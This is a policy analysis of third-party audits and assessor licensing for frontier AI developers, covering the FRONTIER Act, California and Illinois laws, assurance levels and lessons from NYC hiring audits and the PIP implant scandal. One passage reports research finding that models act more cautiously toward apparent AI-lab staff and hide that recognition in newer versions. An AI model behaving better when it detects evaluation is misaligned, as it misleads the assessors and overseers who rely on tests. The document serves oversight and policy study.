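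The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" and "very large" developers also exceed certain levels of revenue and AI spending. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

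Two of the duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) involve an outside assessor. A large developer would need an annual compliance audit, in which a third party checks whether the company followed its own framework. A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO for a continuing adequacy assessment, which asks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The start dates allow for a shortage of assessors. Compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, but the adequacy duty, the most demanding in the bill, would begin a year after the government first licensed an IVO with capacity for a client, and so would never begin if no competent IVO appeared.

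The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who is covered | What is required | Start date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Hire an external auditor; no date for finishing | Hire by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary pledge |
| California SB 813 | Nobody is obliged; AI auditors can apply to become IVOs | The state must set criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2027; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Law, signed September 9, 2026 |
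| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Published framework and annual independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Law, signed July 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework and incident reports | January 1, 2027 | Law, not yet in effect |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluation and risk reduction; outside evaluators for signatories, with exceptions | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Act in force; signing the code is optional |
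| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Annual audit against the developer's own framework | One year after enactment | Bill in House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO | One year after the first available IVO gets a license | Same bill |

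Compulsory schemes can also fail, because a law can require an audit before a reliable method exists. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. If every covered developer needs an audit by a fixed date, assessors will sell whatever methods they have. Developers will treat the audit as a routine expense, and the public may take the result as proof of safety.

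A shortage of assessors makes this worse. Compulsory audits should create the steady demand that assessors have lacked, but new firms need time to hire and learn the work. Illinois's delay until 2028 is sensible for this reason, though AI is developing so quickly that the models auditors see in 2028 may be very different from those the legislature had in mind.

Under compulsory assessment, companies can't refuse an audit, so they have a strong reason to lobby over its scope, and a single national law gives them one place to do it. A voluntary scheme doesn't provoke the same lobbying because a company that dislikes the terms can decline to take part.

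### Who joins when they don't have to

If companies can refuse assessment, the ones that volunteer may be those that need it least. A careful developer already keeps good records, expects to pass and can probably do so without delaying a release. A careless developer faces the same fee, plus the cost of fixing whatever the auditor finds and the embarrassment of a bad report, so it is less likely to join.

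In economic theory, voluntary certification can spread to all but the worst companies if customers and insurers assume the worst of any company without a certificate. The best uncertified companies get certified to set themselves apart, which makes the rest look even worse, so the next best follow. Something like this can happen when buyers care about the certificate, as many kosher shoppers do, but frontier AI customers have less reason to care.

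Even if the process ran its full course, it would leave out the most careless company. This is tolerable for food, because shoppers can avoid the uncertified brand, but nobody can avoid a pandemic or a large cyberattack by refusing to buy the model behind it. If five of six developers join a scheme and the sixth is the reckless one, the scheme may remove very little of the risk.

A voluntary certificate that is easy to get can attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared websites with and without privacy and trust seals. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. Honest sites had less need of a seal, and the certifier did too little to keep dishonest ones out. Frontier AI developers, unlike websites, are few and closely watched, but the result is still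 a reason not to judge a voluntary scheme by how many companies sign up.

Liability protection would also change which developers seek certification, because it is worth most to a company that expects lawsuits. This would help if the assessor is strict, since the reward would attract some of the riskier developers that a purely voluntary scheme misses, but a lax assessor would give those developers protection without making them any safer. Strict assessment therefore matters even more for a liability reward than for a voluntary scheme.

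Whether a company signs a voluntary commitment probably depends at least as much on what the text demands, who wrote it and the consequences of refusing as on how careful the company is. Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, but a year later its chief executive drafted the White House accord. Microsoft and Amazon were both on the European Commission's list of signatories to the code in August 2025, but neither signed the accord. It is unlikely that the three companies' level of care changed enough in that year to explain these decisions.

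Compulsory assessment solves most of this problem for the companies it covers, because reckless developers have to submit too. The problem remains for developers the law doesn't cover, which might fall just below a spending threshold or operate from a country with no such rule.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have backed

Both companies have supported more outside assessment than any American law yet requires of them. Both signed the EU's code, which involves outside evaluators, and the White House accord. OpenAI went further in September 2026, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including compulsory third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind.

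Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but not to undergo an outside audit. Anthropic has since proposed a federal scheme that would give government more control over what counts as safe than OpenAI's would. After signing the accord, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion", which suggests he didn't think the accord had settled the matter.

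Critics have several objections, some of which don't assume that the companies are insincere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which includes third-party audits and a safety condition on government purchasing. It argues that the blueprint is "a sequence with unstated prerequisites", although it looks like a list of duties. On this reading, a company can sincerely support audits that nobody can carry out yet.

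Others think audits are the wrong thing to ask for, or at least too little. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters after the accord that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues report that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. On this view, a developer that offers to hire an auditor is choosing the least burdensome constraint available. The suspicion is stronger when audits are combined with protection from lawsuits, or with a federal law that would displace state rules, as the FRONTIER Act would.

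It is reasonable to suspect companies' motives for supporting a rule, but the suspicion proves less than critics sometimes suggest. A company can favor a rule because it would bind careless rivals, which is also a good reason for the public to want it. Support for a specific duty with a date and a penalty is better evidence of commitment than a signature on a one-page accord. OpenAI and Anthropic will have a chance to provide that evidence in 2027, when the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will probably need support for a new bill.

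## Deciding what the assessor must attest

A law that requires an audit also has to define what the assessor is vouching for. An assessor can attest that a developer has a system for managing AI risks, that it followed its own safety framework, that its safeguards are good enough, or that a particular model passed particular tests. The developer can call itself "independently assessed" in all four cases, and most readers won't notice the difference.

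### One developer, four certificates

Larkfield is a fictional frontier developer with $3 billion in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over the past three years. In its safety framework, Larkfield promises that staff will test each new flagship model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a committee will "consider" the results before release. The framework also has a vague paragraph on theft and another on models that only employees use.

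Larkfield starts with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for AI management systems. To conform, Larkfield needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, assessments of its AI systems' risks and effects, internal audits and a way to correct problems. It has all of these, so it passes. But Larkfield chooses which activities the management system covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The certifier attests that Larkfield manages risk in an orderly way, but not how much risk remains.

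The next option is a compliance audit, as proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. The auditor would report whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. Larkfield would pass this audit too, because it ran its tests and the minutes show that the committee considered the results for 40 minutes. The auditor could recommend better ways of complying with the framework, but wouldn't have to object that the committee was free to release the model whatever the results were.

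A compliance audit can reward companies for promising less. A rival that promised much more than Larkfield and missed one commitment would get a worse report, so its lawyers might advise it to promise less next year. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, including on cybersecurity and internal use, but a company could still cover every required topic weakly.

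An adequacy assessment needs criteria from outside the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developed 65 weighted criteria to assess what the frameworks of 12 AI companies commit them to. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs itself. An adequacy assessor would apply similar criteria to a company's practice as well as its documents.

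Larkfield fails this assessment. Its employees use a version of the model that has no safety filters and can run code on the company's servers. Several hundred of them can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). No test result would oblige the committee to delay a release. None of this violates Larkfield's framework. But adequacy is a matter of judgment, and another competent assessor might be more lenient. A favorable finding would also reveal little about models Larkfield hadn't built yet.

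The FRONTIER Act wouldn't expose any of this, because Larkfield is too small for the bill's adequacy requirement to apply. Larkfield would face only the compliance audit, which it passes.

Finally, Larkfield hires a firm to test its public chatbot. The firm spends three weeks trying to get help with making a pathogen. The filters block every attempt, so the firm attests that the model passed. Customers may find this useful, but the firm never saw the unfiltered version. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a sound finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. The same error can occur if a developer relaxes a filter after the test, or if a model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat helps once other software has split the job into small steps. A thief who copies the weights from a poorly guarded training server can also run the model without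 any of the product's safeguards.

Some outside testing isn't meant to support a certificate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, lists three uses for third-party assessors. They can confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise and staff when the developer is short of them. So a company that mentions "third-party assessment" might mean only that it hired specialist help.

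### How hard the assessor looked

The same claim can be based on three weeks of testing or three years of monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such cases. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and scope | Access | What auditors take on trust | Cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; one system | Use of several versions, some with filters off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
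| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; one or more systems and wider company practice | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving them | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all company activities | Full internals of every model, any process, all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
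| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; the whole company, including its hardware | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say "most advanced" could, for example, mean any company whose best system in the past year came within three months of the state of the art. Their 2027 dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

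An AAL-1 auditor would hear about Larkfield's unfiltered model only if Larkfield mentioned it. At AAL-2 an employee might bring it up in an interview, and at AAL-3 the auditors should find it themselves. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are better at catching mistakes than fraud, and an AAL-1 review would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

A high level doesn't make up for a weak claim. An auditor with complete access could be almost certain that Larkfield followed its framework, but that wouldn't make the framework any better. A certificate should therefore state both the claim and the level. The FRONTIER Act would require adequacy assessors to describe their methods and any limits on their access. Its list of required contents doesn't include a confidence grade, which most readers couldn't work out for themselves.

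### What tests could show in 2026

As of September 2026, no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). The developers' own forum agrees that tests of dangerous capabilities lack technical standards, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

Even a carefully run test may measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, which might test real hacking ability or only skill at puzzles. Questions about pathogens might likewise measure only general knowledge of microbiology. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's answers. An assessor who repeats a developer's test sometimes finds mistakes in how the developer ran it.

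A failed safety test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but if it doesn't write one, it may lack the ability, or the assessor may not have found the right way to ask.

The model may also react to the person testing it. In August 2026 the nonprofit AI lab Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same and changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs. If they treat assessors similarly, an assessor will see better behavior than an ordinary user does. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user, but newer ones don't, which makes the problem harder to detect. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to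 solve it.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants assessors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is skeptical of having people review random conversations, because that doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. They may both be right, since samples from real use can show whether a test was realistic but can't replace a deliberate search for dangers that haven't appeared yet.

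Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, and that companies promise not to train models on the test material. Assessors could also plant distinctive data in a test to help reveal later whether a company had broken that promise. These steps make cheating harder, but they don't ensure that the test measures the right thing.

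### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate needs an expiry date because risks can grow even when the model stays the same. Attackers find new ways around the model's filters, experienced safety staff leave, and assessors discover that an old test missed something. The certificate also needs a list of events that cancel it early, since a company can change its models long before the expiry date.

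Brundage and colleagues propose self-expiring certificates whose stated conditions include the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model. Each certificate also defines which changes are big enough to require a new review. Obvious candidates would be a new model, a weaker filter, access to a powerful new tool or the theft of a model's weights. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors matter, but AI has no agreed equivalent. If the list is too short, the certificate will remain valid after the facts behind it have changed, but if every small adjustment cancels the certificate, developers may put off useful safety fixes to avoid another review.

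Under the FRONTIER Act, an adequacy assessor would report at least every six months. If the assessor decided between reports that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer. The government could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model.

These are useful powers, but neither a new model nor an incident would automatically cancel a favorable finding. The seven days begin only once the assessor decides. A developer that discovered a theft of its weights would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, but the bill's incident-reporting rule doesn't require it to tell the assessor. The annual compliance audit has no early-update rule. It would be safer to suspend a certificate automatically after certain events and let the assessor restore it after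 a review.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

An assessor needs a standard for judging whether safeguards are adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is broadly the risk that a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping human control. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary from Rep. Trahan's office, calls this balance of benefits and risk the benchmark for the assessor's work.

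In the simplest case, a model with expected benefits B passes if

B > p × L

where p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and the catastrophe in question would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that catastrophe is below 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

No assessor could measure such a probability directly. As a statistical rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To establish a rate below 1 in 500 from a clean record alone, an assessor would need about 1,500 comparable models, each used for a year without a catastrophe. An assessor could instead estimate the probability of each step towards a catastrophe, such as somebody trying, the model helping and the attempt succeeding, and multiply the results. But if each of those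 three estimates could be off by a factor of three, the combined estimate could be off by a factor of 27.

The benefits are somewhat easier to estimate, since revenue roughly indicates what a model is worth to customers. But revenue leaves out gains and losses to people who aren't customers. The bill also doesn't define the baseline against which benefits should be measured. If a competitor already sells a model that is almost as good, a new one might add very little, even though its total benefits would look enormous.

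Even with perfect measurements, the benchmark could give strange results. A model with benefits worth $1 trillion could pass despite a nearly 10% chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. A developer could also pass without adding a cheap filter that would halve the risk, if the total benefits were large enough.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, accepts the underlying principle. It argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers should estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. That estimate should include the chance that they failed to anticipate or detect a dangerous ability. MIRI finds that almost none of the developers' public frameworks include such estimates, so an assessor applying the FRONTIER Act would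 have to produce most of them from scratch.

Fathom likes the bill's single public standard. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so competing assessors should work out the details. This is a good reason to keep specific tests out of a statute, but assessors would still have to measure the same things, with the same uncertainty. The Commerce Department would have some control by setting minimum requirements for assessments and approving each assessor's methods.

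Critics and supporters also disagree about who would weigh the costs and benefits in practice. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves this analysis to companies with a strong incentive to release their models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that a licensed assessor would see the developer's full operations and judge its safeguards. Both are partly right, because the assessor would give an opinion but the developer would normally decide whether to release the model. For a company of Larkfield's size, no outside assessor would have to apply the benchmark.

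An assessor can check whether a developer has left out a known and affordable safeguard, and whether its existing safeguards hold up under attack. This would be easier than comparing benefits and risks, so the law could require it first and leave that comparison to public officials. The assessor would give the officials a range of estimates and the assumptions behind them.

### New York City's hiring audits

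The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's law on auditing hiring tools, whose scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required an annual "bias audit" of automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor compares how a tool treats people of different sexes and races, and the employer posts a summary online. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish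 a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although discrimination laws would still apply.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias, because it misses differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 people, of whom 18 are men. The audit would report a ratio of 1, meaning no difference between the groups, even though women were interviewed at about 0.11 times the rate of men.

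Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to job seekers from only 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore exempt itself by deciding that its recruiters have enough influence over the decision. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several clients of one adviser set their audits aside after the city issued this definition.

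Employers also had a financial reason not to publish audits. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. Frontier AI laws that set revenue or computing thresholds leave companies less room to exempt themselves, but a developer that fears lawsuits would still have a financial reason to want a narrow audit.

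The published audits also had problems. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, partly because the city keeps no central collection. Most audits reported ratios that met the federal rule of thumb. But many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and the researchers showed that accounting for these gaps could often put the tools below that threshold. The law also doesn't require auditors to look at age or disability.

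The city's enforcement did little to make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials had examined 32 published audits and identified one problem, whereas the state's reviewers found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city relied on complaints to find violations, yet 75% of the reviewers' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Better enforcement should produce more audits and more accurate ones, but Local Law 144 will still allow employers to use a tool that does badly in its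 audit.

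## Licensing the assessors

New York City never licensed its bias auditors, so employers could hire any independent auditor. Choosing a frontier developer's assessor this way would be risky, since hardly anyone outside the company can tell a good assessment from a bad one. A government can approve assessors in advance, but it has to decide whether to approve the firm, its staff or its methods.

### Firms, people or methods

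Suppose a small firm tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Licensing the firm means that somebody has examined its conflicts of interest and how it checks its own reports, but the license may stay valid after the firm's two best biologists leave. A government could instead register the biologists, as it does doctors, and remove dishonest ones from the register. But a registered biologist can still work for a firm that lets its clients soften its reports. Approving the test makes results easier to compare between firms, but the test may be out of date within months, and a careless firm can still run it badly.

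The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares certifying individuals, certifying methods and accrediting firms, and starts with individuals. A consortium that includes professional bodies will write a voluntary code of ethics and identify the skills assessors need. A certification or registration scheme for individuals could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government thought the market was too young for the other two options. Certifying a method could suggest a consensus among experts that doesn't exist, and would make it harder for firms to update their work. Accrediting firms would be difficult because their services vary so much and there are few standards to judge them against.

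The roadmap covers a British market of more than 524 companies, most of which presumably never work with a frontier developer. Only a handful of firms can assess frontier developers, so a regulator could examine each firm closely, which weakens the case for starting with individual assessors. The main American schemes start with firms.

### From application to revocation

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on the same day. AB 1405 creates a registry that certain auditors must join, while SB 813 offers optional IVO status to those with proven expertise. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would require a license for anyone who carries out its adequacy assessments.

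| Step | AB 1405: registered auditor | SB 813: designated IVO | FRONTIER Act: licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Business details, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure | Qualifications, proposed benchmarks and methods, supporting documents | A plan covering methods, corrective action, staff and subcontractors |
| Proof of competence | No test at registration; each audit team must have the necessary skills between them | The agency considers the applicant's expertise and independence | The plan gives staff qualifications; the government must find the applicant independent of the AI industry |
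| Approval of methods | None; the auditor names the standards it uses | Depends on criteria the agency has yet to write | The government must find every part of the plan adequate |
| Monitoring | Updates within 90 days of a material change; a public channel for reporting misconduct | Yearly report on methods, governance and funding | Reports on funding; self-audits of staff and leadership |
| Loss of status | Any violation is grounds for removal, after notice and a chance to fix or contest it | The agency must write procedures that consider six kinds of failure | Six findings that each require revocation |

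Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029, anyone must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with state law. The agency doesn't have to judge the quality of an applicant's procedures, and the registry must state that a listing is not an endorsement. The conduct rules are stricter. An auditor can't review its own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. Nobody can negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The auditor also can't stop its employees from reporting its violations to the state.

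AB 1405 makes its independence rules easier for licensed accountants, who are treated as meeting them if they follow their own profession's standards. Complaints about these accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. The board has long experience disciplining accountants but probably little experience judging whether someone tested a model properly.

SB 813 gives the state more room to be selective. According to the text that GovBuddy reprints, the agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable measures. Its procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO must consider poor documentation, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, lapses in cybersecurity, departures from appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The law doesn't specify how serious any of these has to be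 before the agency acts.

Competence in AI assessment is also hard to judge from a résumé. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next, so an assessor has to run each test many times. Conventional software auditors also expect to read the code, but code explains much less about how an AI model behaves. A licensing office that counted only years of auditing experience could approve the wrong firms.

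The FRONTIER Act is the most demanding of the three. Under the U.S. House text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and expert panels on particular risks could advise on who gets a license. An applicant would have to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology. It could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists but would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

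Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models assessed reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No plan could meet that standard if it were read literally, because an assessor can't ensure anything about a model that somebody else controls. A cautious official might therefore license nobody, while a relaxed one might treat the finding as a formality. A better test would be whether the plan is likely to detect serious weaknesses.

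Several grounds for revocation are conventional, such as a misleading plan, lost independence or a failure to follow the plan. Obsolete methods are a less common ground but a sensible one for AI. The most ambitious ground would require the Under Secretary to revoke the license if models that the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its license only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out the remedy.

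Suppose an IVO approves a developer's security, and thieves then copy a model's weights through a server that the IVO never examined. If the government concludes that the safeguards were inadequate, the IVO loses its license. If the IVO had warned about the server and the developer had ignored the warning, the IVO keeps its license. This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to examine security thoroughly, but also a reason to fill their reports with recommendations so that they can point to one after a disaster.

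Because catastrophes are rare, a bad assessor could also pass the results test and keep its license for years through luck. Reading its annual paperwork is a poor substitute for inspecting its finished assessments. As under Ball's scheme, the government might also hesitate to revoke the license of an IVO with several big clients, because the bill sets no period for them to find a replacement.

The bill also leaves a large gap, because it wouldn't require a license for the third party that audits a large developer's compliance each year. The auditor would need only "demonstrated competence", and the developer would be the first to judge that. The fictional Larkfield, which is too small to need the adequacy assessment, could go through the whole scheme without being examined by a licensed assessor.

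### Accreditation under international standards

Most certifiers in other industries are overseen by a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, rather than by an office built for one technology. The accreditation body checks them against international standards, typically by examining their records and watching their auditors at work. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, no one who carried out an evaluation can decide whether to grant the certificate, and a certifier can't certify a product it designed or advised on.

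In July 2025, ISO published a newer standard for certifiers of AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025). It adds AI requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it when they assess those certifiers. It covers staff competence, conflicts of interest and when to suspend or withdraw a client's certificate. It also sets binding rules on audit time, which matter because a certifier can most easily undercut its rivals by spending fewer days on each audit.

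The accreditation system already exists, works across borders and has procedures for complaints and appeals. But it can only accredit certifiers for existing standards. In September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. A certifier could assess companies against that standard very well without ever testing a dangerous model.

AEF-1, a standard written by a group of evaluation organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It could supply some of what a licensing office needs, since it covers the terms under which outsiders test frontier models. But evaluators wrote it for themselves, and meeting it doesn't prove technical skill. A government that adopted it would still need someone other than the evaluators to check that they follow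 it, and a way to judge their expertise in subjects such as biology.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Medical device certification in Europe is the best example of what can go wrong with licensed certifiers, both when the rules are too loose and when a government tightens them.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed approval from a "notified body", a private certifier that a national government has designated. In 1997, PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, which grew out of the German boiler associations.

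PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that it hadn't declared, and its staff hid the evidence before inspections. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It never had the implants tested or examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little of the approved gel. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then some 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

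TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. Courts disagreed about whether that excused it. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued the certifier for €40,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, a court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed that in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. A Paris appeals court found the certifier negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light.

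TÜV Rheinland was a large, experienced firm with a valid designation, and Schmitt lost largely because that designation required so little of the firm. An AI licensing law should therefore specify both who may assess and what they must do, such as testing the model the company actually uses. The FRONTIER Act leaves minimum requirements for assessments to the Under Secretary. The Act would also block most lawsuits like those over PIP. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity exists because no small firm could pay for a catastrophe and few insurers would cover one. But it would leave the threat of losing the license as almost the only incentive for assessors to be careful.

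Europe tightened its rules in stages. From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other countries joined national authorities in examining certifiers. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required surprise audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples, and made every existing certifier apply for designation again.

Many certifiers didn't reapply or took years to be approved. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, about 20 had a new designation, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new rules and certifiers had issued 1,990. The EU feared that hospitals would run out of devices, so in March 2023 it extended the deadline for devices with old certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest types and the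 end of 2028 for the others, if manufacturers met certain conditions.

The stricter licensing was one cause of the delay. The regulation also demanded more evidence from manufacturers, and many applied late. But Europe had cut the number of certifiers just as it gave them more work, so devices approved under the discredited rules stayed on sale for years longer than planned.

The FRONTIER Act's delayed start for adequacy assessments only partly avoids this problem, because the first license would set a deadline for every very large developer at once. If the first IVO could handle only one client, the other developers would have a year to find assessors that might not exist. A start date that depended on the total capacity of licensed IVOs would be safer.

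### Objections to licensing now

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told SB 813's author in August that designating IVOs was premature because California hadn't decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what an audit should examine. It warned that the state might favor particular methods before anyone knew which were best. The group also complained that the bill didn't require applicants to have minimum experience, a track record, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods. It wanted California to use international standards and accreditation.

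The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may do them. Several California bills had already lost their audit requirements in the legislature, and trade associations had argued against AB 1405 that there were no proper standards for auditors or ways to hold them to account. The state will never require audits if it waits for qualified auditors first, but also waits to qualify auditors until audits are required.

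The Business Software Alliance is right that a badly informed license could do harm. A government can reduce that risk by licensing narrowly at first. OSHA recognizes laboratories for particular standards, and an AI office could similarly license a firm only for, say, testing whether models help with cyberattacks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, is also trying to agree on shared methods for evaluating advanced AI, and has produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

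Licensing may also entrench the first assessors to get licenses. Early IVOs will help define what counts as a normal assessment, and a later applicant with a better method may have to explain why it differs. Delay and cost also keep small firms out. The UK roadmap cites a survey on the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for computer security products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed away because of the expense.

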